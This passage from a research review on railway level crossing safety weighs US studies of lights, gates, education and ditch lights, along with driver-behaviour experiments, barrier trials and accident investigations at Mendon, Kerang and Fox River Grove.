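| More crossings with lights or gates | −1,786 | 19% | −115 | 13% |
| Public education | −1,455 | 15% | −164 | 18% |
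| Brighter lights on trains | −1,279 | 14% | −268 | 29% |
| Closed crossings | −1,040 | 11% | −60 | 7% |

Growing traffic offset some of these gains. More frequent trains added 556 collisions and 157 deaths a year. Busier roads added 201 deaths but had no clear effect on collisions.

The largest item is general road safety, which Mok and Savage measured by the rate of fatal crashes away from crossings. That rate fell by about half as fewer people drove drunk, cars got better brakes and emergency medicine improved. The measure is imperfect because better emergency medicine makes a crash less likely to be fatal but doesn't prevent a car from hitting a train. It may also include some of the benefit of crossing equipment, since states were adding traffic lights at road junctions during the same years.

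Lights and gates account for about a fifth of the fall in collisions. The 65% effectiveness in the before-and-after studies applies only to crossings where the devices were installed. A device can prevent most collisions at those crossings and still have a modest effect on the national total, because most crossings don't get one. The number of crossings with lights or gates rose by only 9,229 in 26 years, or about 16%.

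The one-fifth estimate has its own weakness, which is that it may credit lights and gates with some of the effect of closing crossings. Mok and Savage measured active devices as a share of all public crossings, and that share rose from 26% to 43%. Almost 30% of crossings closed over the same period. The number of active crossings grew by 16%, which would have raised the share to only about 30% if none had closed. When a state closed a little-used crossing with a crossbuck, its share of active crossings went up without anyone installing a light.

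The estimate may also be too low, because Mok and Savage's measure did not count gates added to crossings that already had lights, and the share of active crossings with gates rose from 20% to 53%. They tried a separate variable for gates, but it did not improve the fit. Their result therefore combines the effects of warnings and barriers, and cannot show which prevented the collisions.

Their approach reduces the problem of states choosing dangerous crossings for lights. The states with the most collisions per crossing did not consistently have the most lights. Florida, Indiana and Ohio had many collisions and many active crossings, while Louisiana, Mississippi, Alabama and Arkansas had many collisions and few active crossings. Politics influenced how the federal money was shared out, which makes it easier to separate the effect of lights from the danger that led states to install them.

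### What the lights and gates cost

Mok and Savage estimated that the federal crossing programme cost about $8.5 billion from 1975 to 2001, at 2001 prices, including contributions from states and railways. Federal money typically covered 90% of a project. Dividing the total by the roughly 23,500 additional crossings with gates gives about $360,000 each. This is probably more than the cost of a typical installation, because the programme also paid for bridges, closures, signs and the replacement of old lights.

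A crossing with lights costs about $2,000 a year to maintain, and a gate adds another $1,000. Over a 30-year life, discounted at 7% a year, maintenance adds about half a billion dollars to the cost.

Mok and Savage estimated benefits of $18.7 billion against total costs of $9.0 billion, or about $2.10 for every dollar spent. Two thirds of the benefits came from preventing deaths and serious injuries. Nearly all the rest came from saving drivers time, because they don't have to slow down to look for a train when the lights are off. Slowing from 50 to 20 miles per hour adds about 10 seconds to a trip, which Mok and Savage valued at 3.6 cents. With 13 billion vehicles a year, the time saved was worth $6.2 billion over the life of the equipment.

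Without the time savings, the return falls to about $1.40 for every dollar spent, which is still positive. Lights save time only if drivers slow down at crossings with signs, so the savings are smaller than calculated if many drivers go straight across. Mok and Savage considered their estimate a lower limit because they had counted the cost of the programme's other work as part of the cost of the lights and gates.

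### Public education and brighter trains

Operation Lifesaver, the charity cited earlier for collision totals, began in Idaho in 1972 as a campaign to teach the dangers of crossings. By 1986 it had spread to every state in the study. Its supporters claimed that the first campaign had reduced deaths in Idaho by 40%, but that figure came from a simple comparison of the years before and after. Mok and Savage estimated that a state's collisions fell by 15% and its deaths by 19% after a programme started there.

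If these estimates are right, education was good value, since the whole organisation cost less than $6 million a year, even with an allowance for volunteers' time. But Mok and Savage recorded only whether a state had a programme, not how active it was. Anything else a state did to improve crossing safety around the time its programme began could also have inflated the result.

Savage later tested how the amount of education affected safety in *Does Public Education Improve Rail-Highway Crossing Safety?* (2006), which counted the talks and training sessions Operation Lifesaver gave per 1,000 crossings in 46 states from 1996 to 2002. The annual rate ranged from 69 in Michigan to 1,561 in Rhode Island. It also changed a lot from year to year within a state, often because an energetic volunteer had arrived or retired, which had little to do with how dangerous the crossings were.

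States had fewer collisions when they held more talks. The elasticity was −0.11, so doubling the number of talks would reduce collisions by about 7%. The estimated effect on deaths was half as large, and Savage could not rule out that it was zero. Deaths are much rarer than collisions, so a real effect would be harder to detect. Education seems to help, but the second study gives weaker support for the large reduction in deaths that Mok and Savage had estimated.

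The evidence for brighter train lights is weaker. A federal rule required most locomotives to have two extra lamps, called ditch lights, by the end of 1997. The lamps sit low on the front and form a triangle with the main headlight. The triangle appears to grow as the train approaches, which helps drivers judge the train's distance and speed. Mok and Savage estimated that fitting ditch lights to every locomotive reduced collisions by 29% and deaths by 44%.

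Ditch lights, however, arrived everywhere at about the same time. Mok and Savage did not know how quickly each state's trains got them, so they assumed the same steady pace across the country. Studying states separately therefore has no advantage here, because no state without ditch lights was left for comparison.

Other safety efforts began in the same years. In October 1995 a commuter train hit a school bus at Fox River Grove, Illinois, and killed seven children. Afterwards railways paid for television advertisements, trees and bushes beside the track were cleared in some areas, and signs with a telephone number for reporting emergencies gradually appeared at crossings. Mok and Savage suggested that these efforts might explain part of the surprisingly large effect.

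Savage's second study does not settle the matter. Its results imply that collisions fell by about 20% between 1996, when about a third of locomotives had the new lights, and 1998, when all of them did. Mok and Savage's results imply a 21% fall. But both studies cover those years and have the same problem, so their agreement adds little evidence. For deaths, the later study implies a fall of about 20% and the earlier one 32%.

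Horton and daSilva (2013), in *Success Factors in the Reduction of Highway–Rail Grade Crossing Incidents*, used a different method and attributed 34.6% of the fall in collisions from 1994 to 2003 to safer commercial drivers and 15.6% to more visible trains. They sorted collisions by their recorded details, so a fall in collisions involving lorries, for example, would count towards commercial-driver safety even if new gates had kept the lorries off the tracks. They discussed upgraded devices separately and did not give them a percentage.

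Savage's two studies also gave different estimates for lights and gates. The elasticity of collisions with respect to the share of crossings with active devices was −0.49 in the first and −0.81 in the second. Both show fewer collisions where more crossings have active devices, but the size of the effect depends on the years studied and the variables included. The one-fifth share is therefore approximate.

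### Where collisions happen now

In many countries a large share of collisions now happens at crossings with active devices, partly because so many crossings have them. For example, 100 identical crossings with only signs might have 10 collisions a year in total. If the authorities put lights at 80 of them and the lights prevent 60% of collisions there, those 80 crossings will have 3.2 collisions a year and the other 20 will have 2. The total falls by almost half, but 62% of the remaining collisions happen at crossings with lights.

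*Railway level crossings* (Kamphuis, 2021), a review for the European Commission, reports that 49% of the roughly 105,000 crossings in the EU were passive, but 60% of crashes in 2016 took place at active ones. The average active crossing therefore had about 44% more crashes than the average passive crossing. This resembles the American pattern from 1978, and without traffic counts we cannot tell from it how well the devices work.

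Crossing safety in Europe improved from 2010 to 2016 and then largely stopped improving up to 2022, according to the EU's railway agency, ERA (2024). The international railway association UIC (2025) reported that crossing accidents rose by 16% in 2024, particularly at active crossings. Eurostat's *Railway safety statistics in the EU* (2025) counts 750 railway deaths in 2024, about a quarter of them at level crossings. The 2024 rise in accidents could be due to chance or to more traffic at active crossings, so it does not show that lights and barriers have become less effective.

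These totals are also not comparable with American ones. The EU counts an accident only if it kills or seriously injures someone, causes at least €150,000 of damage or stops trains on a main line for six hours or more. American railways have to report every collision between a train and a road user, however minor.

More than half of US crossing deaths happened at passive crossings when Mok and Savage were writing. Passive crossings made up 57% of public crossings in 2001, so deaths per crossing were probably similar for both types. But far fewer people used the passive ones, and Mok and Savage estimated that the risk to each road user was at least four times as high there as at active crossings. Missouri may have had a similar difference in risk despite its even split in 2025.

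Britain has so few level-crossing deaths that the split between types of crossing can change completely from one year to the next. *Level crossings*, a page from the rail-safety body RSSB, lists five deaths and six collisions between trains and road vehicles at about 5,500 crossings in the year to March 2025. Four of the dead were pedestrians on footpath crossings, and the fifth person died at an automatic half-barrier crossing. If two of the footpath deaths had happened at half-barrier crossings instead, barriers would have looked much worse.

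Evans and Hughes (2019), in *Traverses, delays and fatalities at railway level crossings in Great Britain*, estimated deaths per traverse, which is a better measure of risk than the number of deaths at each type of crossing. A traverse is one person going over a crossing once. Pedestrians at passive crossings had the highest rate, about a thousand times that of people in vehicles at railway-controlled crossings, where staff or equipment check that the road is clear before a signal lets the train through. This difference is not the effect of the equipment alone, because it also reflects whether people were on foot or in vehicles.

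Evans and Hughes also compared the two main types of active crossing on public roads. Railway-controlled crossings keep the road closed for longer, but were about ten times safer than automatic ones, where nobody checks for cars on the tracks. Using the official British values for lost time and for preventing a death, Evans and Hughes calculated that the time saved by automatic crossings was usually worth more than preventing the additional casualties. Britain has nevertheless kept many of its railway-controlled crossings.

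## Observed driver behaviour at signs, lights and gates

Collision totals are rarely enough to establish what a driver saw or decided just before reaching the tracks. *Driver Behavior at Highway-Railroad Grade Crossings* (Yeh and Multer, 2008), a research review for the Federal Railroad Administration, reports that the US Department of Transportation's inspector general attributed 94% of crossing accidents from 1994 to 2003 to risky driving or poor judgement. That figure includes both drivers who never noticed the crossing and drivers who steered round a lowered gate.

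Gil, Multer and Yeh (2009), in *Effects of Active Warning Reliability on Motorist Compliance at Highway-Railroad Grade Crossings*, call a violation intentional when the driver consciously ignores the signals, and unintentional when the driver fails to notice them or doesn't understand what to do. They add that some drivers are so close when the lights come on that stopping may seem unsafe. Flashing lights can alert a driver who was daydreaming, but a driver who has seen the lights and decided to go needs either a reason to believe them or an obstacle.

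### Why drivers at signs miss the train

Yeh and Multer conclude that drivers generally don't expect a train at a crossing and sometimes don't look for one. The expectation is nearly always right. Crossings with signs averaged 5.4 trains a day in 1978. If trips and trains fall evenly across the day, the chance of arriving in the 20 seconds before a train is 5.4 × 20 ÷ 86,400, or about one in 800. Someone who crosses twice a day without looking would meet such a train about once in 400 days, and looking would have made no difference on all the other trips.

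Yeh and Multer also report that drivers who knew a crossing were more likely to have an accident there than drivers who didn't. Habit may be the reason, but people use familiar crossings far more often, so they would have more accidents there even if they were just as careful as they were elsewhere.

Most drivers recognise the crossbuck and the advance warning sign, but many don't know where the signs stand in relation to the tracks or what they have to do when they see one. A stop sign is clearer, but few drivers obey it at a crossing, which may help to explain why studies disagree about whether stop signs reduce collisions. Some engineers worry that drivers who get used to ignoring stop signs at crossings will ignore them elsewhere. The Federal Highway Administration has made the give-way sign the default. Drivers understand it better than a crossbuck alone, but its effect on their behaviour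 is mixed.

A driver who sees a train still has to judge its speed. From a car near the tracks, an approaching train barely moves sideways, so the main clue to its speed is how fast it seems to grow. For a train of width w at distance d and speed v, the angle it fills in the driver's view grows by roughly w × v ÷ d² each second. A train 10 feet wide, travelling at 60 miles per hour and 20 seconds away, looks about two thirds as wide as the full moon and grows by less than a fiftieth of a degree per second. At five seconds away it grows 16 times as fast, but by then a loaded lorry has no time to cross. It is hard to know how many collisions are caused by misjudging a train's speed, because the accident reports can be identical for a driver who misjudged it and one who never looked.

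### Head checks on the road in Victoria

In *On-road driving studies to understand why drivers behave as they do*, Lenné, Salmon and colleagues (2013) measured how much drivers look. They had 22 people drive an instrumented car along a 30-kilometre route around Bendigo, in Victoria, Australia. Half were novices (average age 19) and half were experienced drivers (average age 45). The route had ten crossings: five with lights and boom gates, one with lights only, three with stop signs and one with a give-way sign. The researchers counted a head check whenever the driver's head turned more than 30 degrees from straight ahead.

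| Crossing | Head checks by novices | Head checks by experienced drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Lights and boom gate | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Stop sign | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Give-way sign | 5.2 | 5.9 |

Drivers looked for trains much more at crossings with signs, although only the difference between the give-way sign and the boom gates was statistically significant. At stop signs they checked in roughly the last 40 metres, while at the give-way sign experienced drivers began looking about 310 metres away and novices about 180 metres away. Lenné and colleagues suggest that drivers could see further along the track at the give-way sign, or that rumble strips on the approach prompted them to look.

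They also conclude that novices expect active warnings even at crossings with signs. The counts give this little support, since novices checked about as often as experienced drivers at both kinds of sign. Novices did rely on the equipment at boom gates, where they made less than one check on average. That is reasonable as long as the lights work, but these drivers would be in danger if the lights stayed off when a train came.

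Five head checks at a sign are hard to reconcile with the idea that drivers don't look at all. But the volunteers wore eye trackers and spoke their thoughts aloud as they drove, which probably made them more careful than usual. Almost no trains came during the drives, so the study could not test whether the volunteers would have looked early enough to see one.

### Signs and lights in simulators

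Researchers can include trains in a driving simulator. Minnesota's state transport department was considering a cheap active warning for crossings that had only signs, and Smith (2004) tested it on 25 people in *Reducing Risk Taking at Passive Railroad Crossings With Active Warnings*. Each person completed 120 simulated drives of about a minute, sometimes in fog, along a road with one crossing. A train came in 16 of the 120 drives (13.3%).

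Smith compared four arrangements. One had ordinary signs on the approach and at the crossing. Another kept the approach sign but added flashing red lights at the crossing. The other two also had the red lights, but replaced the approach sign with either flashing yellow lights or an electronic sign with a flashing message.

Drivers hit the train or raced across ahead of it more often when the approach sign was ordinary than when it flashed. They also drove more slowly with a flashing sign when a train was coming in clear weather. An early warning therefore seems to help, but the drives with an ordinary sign included those with no lights at the crossing, so some of the difference may come from the red lights there.

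These drives also could not test the effect of rarely meeting a train, because Smith's drivers met one about every eight minutes. A driver who has just seen a train and knows the experiment is about crossings is unlikely to forget to look.

Australian researchers used a simulator to compare how 25 fully licensed drivers aged 20 to 50 responded to stop signs, flashing lights with boom barriers, and ordinary traffic lights. Drivers were less likely to commit violations with either type of light than with stop signs, and the number of violations was similar for both types. Most drivers (72%) preferred the flashing lights to the traffic lights. Barriers may still reduce violations, even though traffic lights did about as well without blocking the road. A sample of 25 drivers is too small to rule out a moderate difference, and drivers may obey traffic lights more readily because they meet them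 every day.

### Drivers who see the lights and cross anyway

Gates can make a large difference on a real road. In a 1997 study described by Gil and colleagues, Meeker, Fox and Weber observed drivers at one crossing before and after gates were added to its flashing lights. The share of drivers who crossed in front of an approaching train fell from 67% to 38%.

Most of the drivers who crossed against the lights had not missed them. Only 13% of them failed to slow down or stop first, while at the gates 52% of those who crossed did so without slowing. For every 100 drivers, the figures work out as follows:

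| | Lights only | Lights and gates |
|---|---|---|
| Slowed or stopped, then crossed before the train | 58 | 18 |
| Crossed before the train without slowing | 9 | 20 |
| Did not cross before the train | 33 | 62 |

At most 9 drivers in 100 could have overlooked the lights completely. Most treated them like a stop sign. They slowed, presumably looked for the train, and drove across. Some may have thought this was legal, because a flashing red light at an ordinary American road junction means stop and then go when the way is clear. Abraham, Datta and Datta, who observed 37 active crossings for a 1998 study, blamed some of the violations on this kind of misunderstanding.

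The gates stopped most of these drivers, but more people drove straight through. Gil and colleagues suggest that drivers who mean to beat a gate think it safest not to slow down. Another possible explanation is that the arm starts to fall a few seconds after the lights come on, so a driver who is already close may speed up to get under it. Metrolink, a commuter railway in southern California, reported that 96.5% of the violations its cameras caught happened before the gate was fully down, which took 12 seconds. Metrolink concluded that most of these drivers were racing the gate and not the train, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Approved Safety Measures*.

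### Long waits and false alarms

Drivers have less reason to obey a warning if it often comes long before the train or when there is no train. The Federal Railroad Administration lists long waits as one reason drivers disregard active devices. Constant-warning-time equipment can shorten many of these waits.

Khattak, Mosby and colleagues (2007), in *Centerline Curbing Treatment at Railroad Crossings for Improved Safety*, measured the effect of waiting at two gated crossings in Nebraska. They filmed thousands of gate closures and counted how often drivers went past a closing or closed gate. In Waverly, each additional minute of closure was associated with about 2% more of these gate rushes, after allowing for traffic and weather. In Fremont, they found no clear effect of closure time. But when Fremont's gates closed and reopened without a train, drivers rushed them about 2.8 times as often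 as in other closures.

The Fremont drivers may have looked along the track and seen nothing coming, which is different from ignoring a true warning because earlier ones were false. A 1987 study by Wilde, Hay and Brites comes closer to showing this second effect. They filmed five active crossings in Ontario, and at one of them half the warnings were false. Drivers there committed more violations than at the other four, which had no false alarms. But because only one crossing was unreliable, something else about that site could have caused the difference.

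Gil and colleagues tested the effect directly in two experiments, using staff at a US government transport research centre. They defined a warning's reliability as

reliability = true warnings ÷ (true warnings + false warnings)

In the first experiment, eight people looked at pictures of lowered gates and flashing red lights for half a second each and chose whether to stop or proceed. They made 300 choices at each of eight reliability levels, from 23% to 97%, and learned after each choice whether it had been right. They stopped more often when the warning was more reliable, usually at a rate slightly above the proportion of true warnings. But the only penalty for wrongly proceeding was an error message, whereas at a real crossing it could be a collision, so even a warning that is usually false may be worth obeying there.

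The second experiment put 25 people in a driving simulator. Each drove a 12-mile course with 24 gated crossings on three occasions, with 40%, 60% or 83% of the warnings true. Sometimes a train came without a warning. Participants could earn a gift certificate worth up to $75 for finishing quickly, and one gate arm was left out at each simulated crossing to make it easier to drive around the gates.

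| Warnings that were true | Violations when a train was coming | Violations when no train was coming |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 74% | 91% |
| 60% | 71% | 80% |
| 83% | 71% | 66% |

Gil and colleagues concluded that drivers who find a warning less credible are more likely to violate it. Their figures support this only for false warnings, when no train was coming. For true warnings, the differences were small and not statistically significant. About half of the violations at true warnings happened after the train had passed, when drivers left before the gate was fully up. Someone crossed ahead of the train at 37%, 29% and 36% of true warnings, with no steady trend.

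This doesn't prove that false alarms are harmless, because the reward for speed may have made violations so common that reliability could make little difference, and 25 people are too few to detect a modest effect. Still, the results fit drivers who check for a train themselves better than drivers who have stopped believing the gate. Such drivers are safest where they can see a long way along the track, since on a blind bend the warning may be their only sign of a train.

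Missed trains affect drivers differently from false alarms. In a 2001 experiment that Gil and colleagues describe, Cotté, Meyer and Coughlin gave drivers an in-car collision warning that either raised many false alarms or missed many dangers. Drivers obeyed the warning when it raised few false alarms, and trusted its silence when it missed few dangers. Because track circuits are fail-safe, their faults tend to cause false alarms instead of missed trains. This protects drivers who trust unlit signals, like the novices in Victoria, but somewhat weakens drivers' belief in flashing ones.

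It is unclear how quickly drivers regain trust in a warning after false alarms. In a simulator study by Chugh and Caird, drivers reacted more slowly to an in-car crossing alert after false alarms, but trusted it again once it became reliable. In field trials of similar displays, drivers who decided that the alerts were unreliable stopped using them, so they could not find out whether the alerts had improved.

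### Closing the gap around the gate

If many drivers notice the warning and decide to cross anyway, a better barrier may stop them when a brighter light would not. Engineers can block the way around an ordinary gate by adding exit gates, lengthening the arms, or putting a barrier along the centre line to keep drivers out of the other lane.

In Nebraska, Khattak and colleagues installed flexible rubber and plastic barriers along the centre line at their two crossings, in Waverly and Fremont, and compared driver behaviour before and after. The comparison covered 1,110 gate closures before and 2,173 after in Waverly, and 2,989 before and 2,137 after in Fremont. Gate rushes fell from 0.23 to 0.15 per closure in Waverly and from 0.18 to 0.13 in Fremont. Adjusted for other influences, such as weather and false closures, the falls were 26% in Waverly and 28% in Fremont.

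U-turns fell by 88% in Waverly and 75% in Fremont, but drivers instead backed up about four times as often as before in Waverly and two and a half times as often in Fremont. Some in Fremont also drove down the wrong side of the barrier to rush the gate or reach another route. Khattak and colleagues considered the trade-off worthwhile, because a car reversing into another usually does less harm than a train hitting a car.

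The Fremont barrier at first stopped short of the gates to leave room for railway vehicles. The researchers thought this gap let drivers through, so they extended the barrier. Wrong-side driving then fell by 78%, but the rate of gate rushes stayed at 0.13 per closure. Many of the drivers who still rushed the gates may have gone under the falling arm, which a centre-line barrier cannot prevent.

North Carolina reported much larger reductions while improving or closing every crossing on the railway between Charlotte and Raleigh to prepare for faster trains. Its best-known result is a 98% fall in violations at Sugar Creek Road in Charlotte, the busiest crossing on the line, with more than 21,000 vehicles a day. Engineers filmed drivers there with the existing ordinary gates, after adding exit gates, and again after adding 50- to 100-foot centre-line barriers, according to the Federal Railroad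 Administration's *North Carolina “Sealed Corridor” Phase I U.S. DOT Assessment Report* (2001).

| Addition to ordinary gates | Place | Fall in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Centre-line barrier | Waverly, Nebraska | 26% |
| Centre-line barrier | Fremont, Nebraska | 28% |
| Centre-line barrier | Sugar Creek Road, Charlotte | 77% |
| Longer arms covering three quarters of the road | Orr Road, Charlotte | 67%, then 84% a year later |
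| Exit gates | Sugar Creek Road, Charlotte | 86% |
| Exit gates and centre-line barrier | Sugar Creek Road, Charlotte | 98% |

The Nebraska figures cover only gate rushes, including those past a closing gate, so they are not directly comparable with the others. If the North Carolina engineers mostly counted drivers who went round a lowered arm, a centre-line barrier would appear more effective in their results.

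The 98% also comes from a single crossing. In its January 2000 proposal for rules on train horns, the Federal Railroad Administration gave the reduction as 97% and said the test of exit gates alone lasted only five months, including the period before installation. Trains were still sounding their horns, which may have strengthened the effect. A short test can also overstate a new device's effect if drivers later learn how to get round it. With the longer arms at Orr Road, violations were lower a year later than in the first test, but the risk remains elsewhere. NCDOT, the state's transport department, describes the reduction from exit gates alone as "up to" 86%.

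Where detectors keep exit gates raised for a car on the tracks, other drivers can follow it through the opening, one after another. The Federal Railroad Administration therefore gives exit gates a lower effectiveness rating with detectors than without. It warns, however, that the lower rating doesn't mean gates with detectors are less safe overall, because the detectors help prevent a car from becoming trapped.

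### From violations to collisions

Because collisions are rare, these studies count violations instead. In 30 days, officials in Naperville, Illinois, recorded more than 340 drivers going round lowered gates. Most violations end safely, so a device could prevent nearly all of them and still fail to prevent the few that end in collisions.

Many violations happen after the train has passed, not in an attempt to beat it. This was true of 60% of violations at the 37 crossings that Abraham and colleagues observed. These drivers risked meeting a second train on another track, but where there was only one track they were probably in little danger. Only 2% of violations came in the last four or five seconds before the train arrived.

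Los Angeles provides a rare comparison of violations and collisions. A well-publicised programme that used cameras to fine drivers reduced violations by 92% and collisions by 72%. Since 8% of the violations and 28% of the collisions remained, each violation was about 3.5 times as likely to end in a collision as before. The cameras may have deterred the more cautious violators, but not the most reckless or those who never noticed the lights.

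Physical obstacles may instead reduce collisions faster than violations. The Federal Railroad Administration suggested this because, as violations fell in North Carolina, the remaining ones happened longer before the train arrived. It made only a small deduction when it used the North Carolina results to estimate the reduction in collisions, lowering 86% to 82% for exit gates and 97% to 92% for exit gates with centre-line barriers. The Texas transport department's list, *Supplementary Safety Measures (SSMs)*, still gives 82% and 92%. If the Los Angeles ratio applied instead, the estimates would be about 67% and 76%.

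The Federal Railroad Administration noted that none of the five permanent American crossings with exit gates had a recorded collision. This is weak evidence that exit gates prevent collisions, because five average crossings would together have only about one collision every 18 years.

Simulator results are even further from real collision rates. The 25 drivers in Gil and colleagues' second experiment passed 1,800 simulated crossings and hit three trains, or one for every 600 crossings. The average gated crossing in 1978 had about one collision for every 18 million vehicles. The simulated drivers met many more trains, had a cash-like reward for hurrying and could not get hurt. Their behaviour can help researchers compare warnings, but a warning that halves violations in a simulator could prevent many more or many fewer than half of real collisions.

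## Accident investigations at signed, lit and gated crossings

An official accident investigation can show how protection failed in one case, whereas counts of collisions and violations show how often it fails. Investigators can reconstruct the failure because they measure the road, download the train's recorder and question survivors. They can often establish to the second what the equipment was doing, but finding out what the driver saw or thought is harder.

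### Mendon: a stop sign on a steep slope

On 27 June 2022 an Amtrak train travelling at 87 mph hit a loaded dump truck at a crossing near Mendon, Missouri. Both locomotives and all eight carriages derailed. The truck driver and three passengers died, and 146 people went to hospital. The crossing had crossbucks and stop signs but no lights or gates.

The dump truck crossed at 5 to 6 mph without stopping, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grade Crossing Collision Between MS Contracting LLC Dump Truck and Amtrak* (2023). Missouri law required the driver to stop between 15 and 50 feet from the nearest rail. But the gravel road climbed 39 inches in the last 30 feet, 13 times the recommended maximum slope. A colleague who drove a similar truck told police that he slowed or stopped on level ground about 150 feet from the tracks instead, because it was hard to get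 moving again on the slope.

An approaching train was also hard to see. The road met the railway at 45 degrees, while design standards recommend at least 75. An investigator sitting in a similar truck had to lean forward and look over his left shoulder to see past the frame of the cab. Trees could hide a train from a driver 50 feet away, though not from one 15 feet away. Drivers therefore had the clearest view on the slope, where stopping was hardest.

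The train's horn first sounded about ten seconds before the collision. At its recorded speed, the truck covered only 75 to 90 feet in that time, so it was still short of the tracks when the horn sounded and could have stopped. The colleague said he normally crossed at about the same speed when no train was coming, and the NTSB took this as a sign that the driver had not seen the train. That inference is plausible, but a driver who saw the train late and tried to get across might also have been unable to speed up on such a slope.

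The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver entering the crossing "for unknown reasons" without stopping, and that the crossing's design contributed. Lights would have required a stop only when a train was coming, and the driver would not have had to look back over his shoulder to detect one, though the slope would have been just as steep. Federal rules did not require lights there, even though passenger trains ran at up to 90 mph.

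The Southeast Missourian's *NTSB Amtrak train was below speed limit before fatal crash in Missouri* reported that residents had raised concerns about the crossing before the crash. Afterwards, the county closed the crossing and the state set aside $50 million for crossing safety. The Missouri Department of Transportation's *MO Railroad Safety Crossing Plan Unveiled One Year After Mendon Crash* describes a plan for 47 passive public crossings on passenger lines. Missouri has more than 1,400 crossings without lights and gates.

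A driver who obeys a stop sign can still fail to notice an approaching train. At Larpent, Victoria, in 2016, a truck stopped 8 to 10 metres from the track for about three seconds, then pulled out in front of a passenger train, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Level crossing collision between truck and passenger train 8753*.

### Sixty collisions at crossings with signs

One such case could be a freak. For NTSB's *Safety at Passive Grade Crossings* (1998), investigators examined 60 collisions at passive crossings between December 1995 and August 1996 and assigned each a primary cause:

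| Primary cause | Collisions |
|---|---|
| Driver failed to look for a train | 16 |
| Driver disregarded a stop sign | 13 |
| Driver was distracted | 10 |
| Driver misjudged the situation | 5 |
| Driver was inattentive | 4 |
| Other driver error | 1 |
| Road conditions | 7 |
| Other causes | 4 |

Driver error was thus the primary cause in 49 of the 60 collisions. But listing a single primary cause can hide how much the road contributed. At 18 of the crossings, the view along the track gave approaching drivers at most half the time they needed to stop safely. At 27, the road and railway did not meet at a right angle. More than half of the public crossings lacked the advance warning sign that federal standards required. If investigators had coded the Mendon collision the same way, they would probably have recorded it as a disregarded stop sign, and the totals would not have included the slope.

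The interviews are more informative than the codes. Investigators spoke to 18 of the 25 surviving drivers. Sixteen had known they were approaching a crossing, but only eight had been aware of the train. A more noticeable crossbuck would have added little for most of these drivers, because they already knew the tracks were there.

All 15 drivers who estimated how many trains used the crossing guessed too low, typically by a factor of two or three. One who crossed every day guessed one or two trains a day, but there were 24. In South Carolina, a rubbish-truck driver with an unobstructed view drove into the path of a freight train. He told investigators that he hadn't looked. He used the crossing daily, and only two trains a day ran there.

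However, drivers may misremember a fatal or frightening event, or describe it in a way that protects themselves. Investigators had to infer from witnesses and physical evidence whether the 35 drivers who died had looked.

The NTSB warned that the sample was not statistically representative, because the agency was more likely to hear about severe accidents. In the sample, 58% of the drivers died, while only 12% of accidents at public passive crossings in 1996 were fatal to anyone.

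Even a random sample of collisions would not give the risk of a collision, because it leaves out the crossings where none happened. The 27 angled crossings are 45% of the sample. If 45% of all passive crossings were angled, we would expect that share even if the angle made no difference. If only 15% were angled, the sample would suggest a large increase in risk, although traffic could still explain some of it.

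In 1996, 11% of public passive crossings nationwide had stop signs, and 20% of the accidents at public passive crossings happened there. The accident rate per crossing was about twice as high with a stop sign as without one. The NTSB did not use this difference to judge whether stop signs work, because engineers may put them at more dangerous crossings.

The NTSB was less cautious about signs in general. In recommendations based on the study, it called the usual combination of signs, road markings and clear sight lines "inadequate in many instances" (NTSB, 1998). The study put the average cost of lights and gates at $150,000 per crossing, or about $14 billion for all 96,759 passive crossings on public roads. A bridge cost about $3 million. The agency therefore recommended a mixture of remedies, including closures and better signs (*Safety Board Says to "Stop, Look, and Listen" at Passive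 Grade Crossings*, NTSB, 1998).

Authorities still sometimes respond to a collision by improving the signs. After a truck collided with The Ghan, a long-distance passenger train, north of Alice Springs in 2024, the Northern Territory upgraded the approach signs and repainted the road markings, according to Napier-Sewell (2026), a safety company's article on the official report. Better signs may help drivers notice the crossing, but they don't show whether a train is coming.

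### Kerang: lights that worked

On 5 June 2007, an articulated truck hit the side of a passenger train at a level crossing at Kerang, in northern Victoria, and tore open two carriages. Eleven passengers died, and 14 other passengers and the truck driver were injured. The crossing had bells and flashing lights but no gates, and the lights were flashing to warn of the train.

The Office of the Chief Investigator's *Level Crossing Collision V/Line Passenger Train 8042 and a Truck Near Kerang* (2007) reports that a trackside monitoring device showed the warning had started at least 25.4 seconds before the train arrived, above the 20-second minimum. The truck was about 700 metres from the crossing when the warning started. The driver should have been able to see the lights from at least 300 metres, or 11 seconds at the truck's estimated speed of 100 km/h.

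The road curved until 106 metres before the crossing, so the lights were not always straight ahead and may have been easier to miss. They were plainly visible on the final straight, but by then it was too late to stop. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react travels 69 metres before braking, which leaves 37 metres to stop a loaded truck. A driver who noticed the lights at 300 metres would have had about 230 metres to brake, which is ample. The truck driver appears to have started braking about 50 metres from the crossing.

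The driver refused to speak to the investigators, so they could not determine why he reacted so late. They considered whether he saw the lights and decided to keep going, saw them but took too long to respond, or did not notice them in time. Deciding to keep going would have been a serious misjudgement for an experienced driver. The available evidence suggested that he first noticed the vehicles waiting on the other side, then the lights and finally the train.

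Several things could have delayed the driver's response to the flashing lights. The sun was almost directly ahead and glared off the road. Only four scheduled trains a day used the line, and he normally reached the crossing at about 1 p.m., half an hour before this train, but a loading delay had put him behind schedule that day. If he had rarely seen the lights flashing there, he might not have been looking for them. The investigators could not establish that any of these factors had affected him.

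Coronial (2013), an AI-generated summary of the coroner's later findings, adds poorly maintained truck brakes as a contributing factor. The official investigators had found no evidence that the truck's condition contributed to the crash. A machine-written summary is weak evidence against their report, but the disagreement is a reason not to blame inattention alone.

People had reported six near misses at the crossing between December 2005 and July 2006. The train operator complained to the authorities about drivers' behaviour, the police wrote an article for the local newspaper, and inspectors checked the lights. In November 2006, seven months before the truck hit the train, officials assessed the crossing with a risk model and ranked it 140th of 143 on an interim list of priorities for improvement.

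By October 2007 the crossing had boom barriers, rumble strips, new signs and automated advance signs that flash when a train is coming. The state also announced 53 of these advance signs for other crossings and rumble strips for 200. An ordinary boom would probably not have stopped a heavy truck at that speed, although the lowered arm might have caught the driver's attention. The advance signs address the likely failure more directly because they warn drivers about 250 metres before the tracks, while there is still room to brake. Victoria made all these changes to the crossing together, so we can't tell from its later record which one helped.

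### Fox River Grove: signals that did not fit together

The crossing at Fox River Grove, Illinois, had lights, a bell and gates, and all of them worked on the morning of 25 October 1995. A school bus had already crossed the tracks and stopped at a red traffic light on the far side. The bus was more than 38 feet long, but there were only 28.5 feet between the rail and the stop line, and about three feet of the bus remained in the train's path. The gate came down on the side of the bus, and a commuter train hit the back, killing seven pupils.

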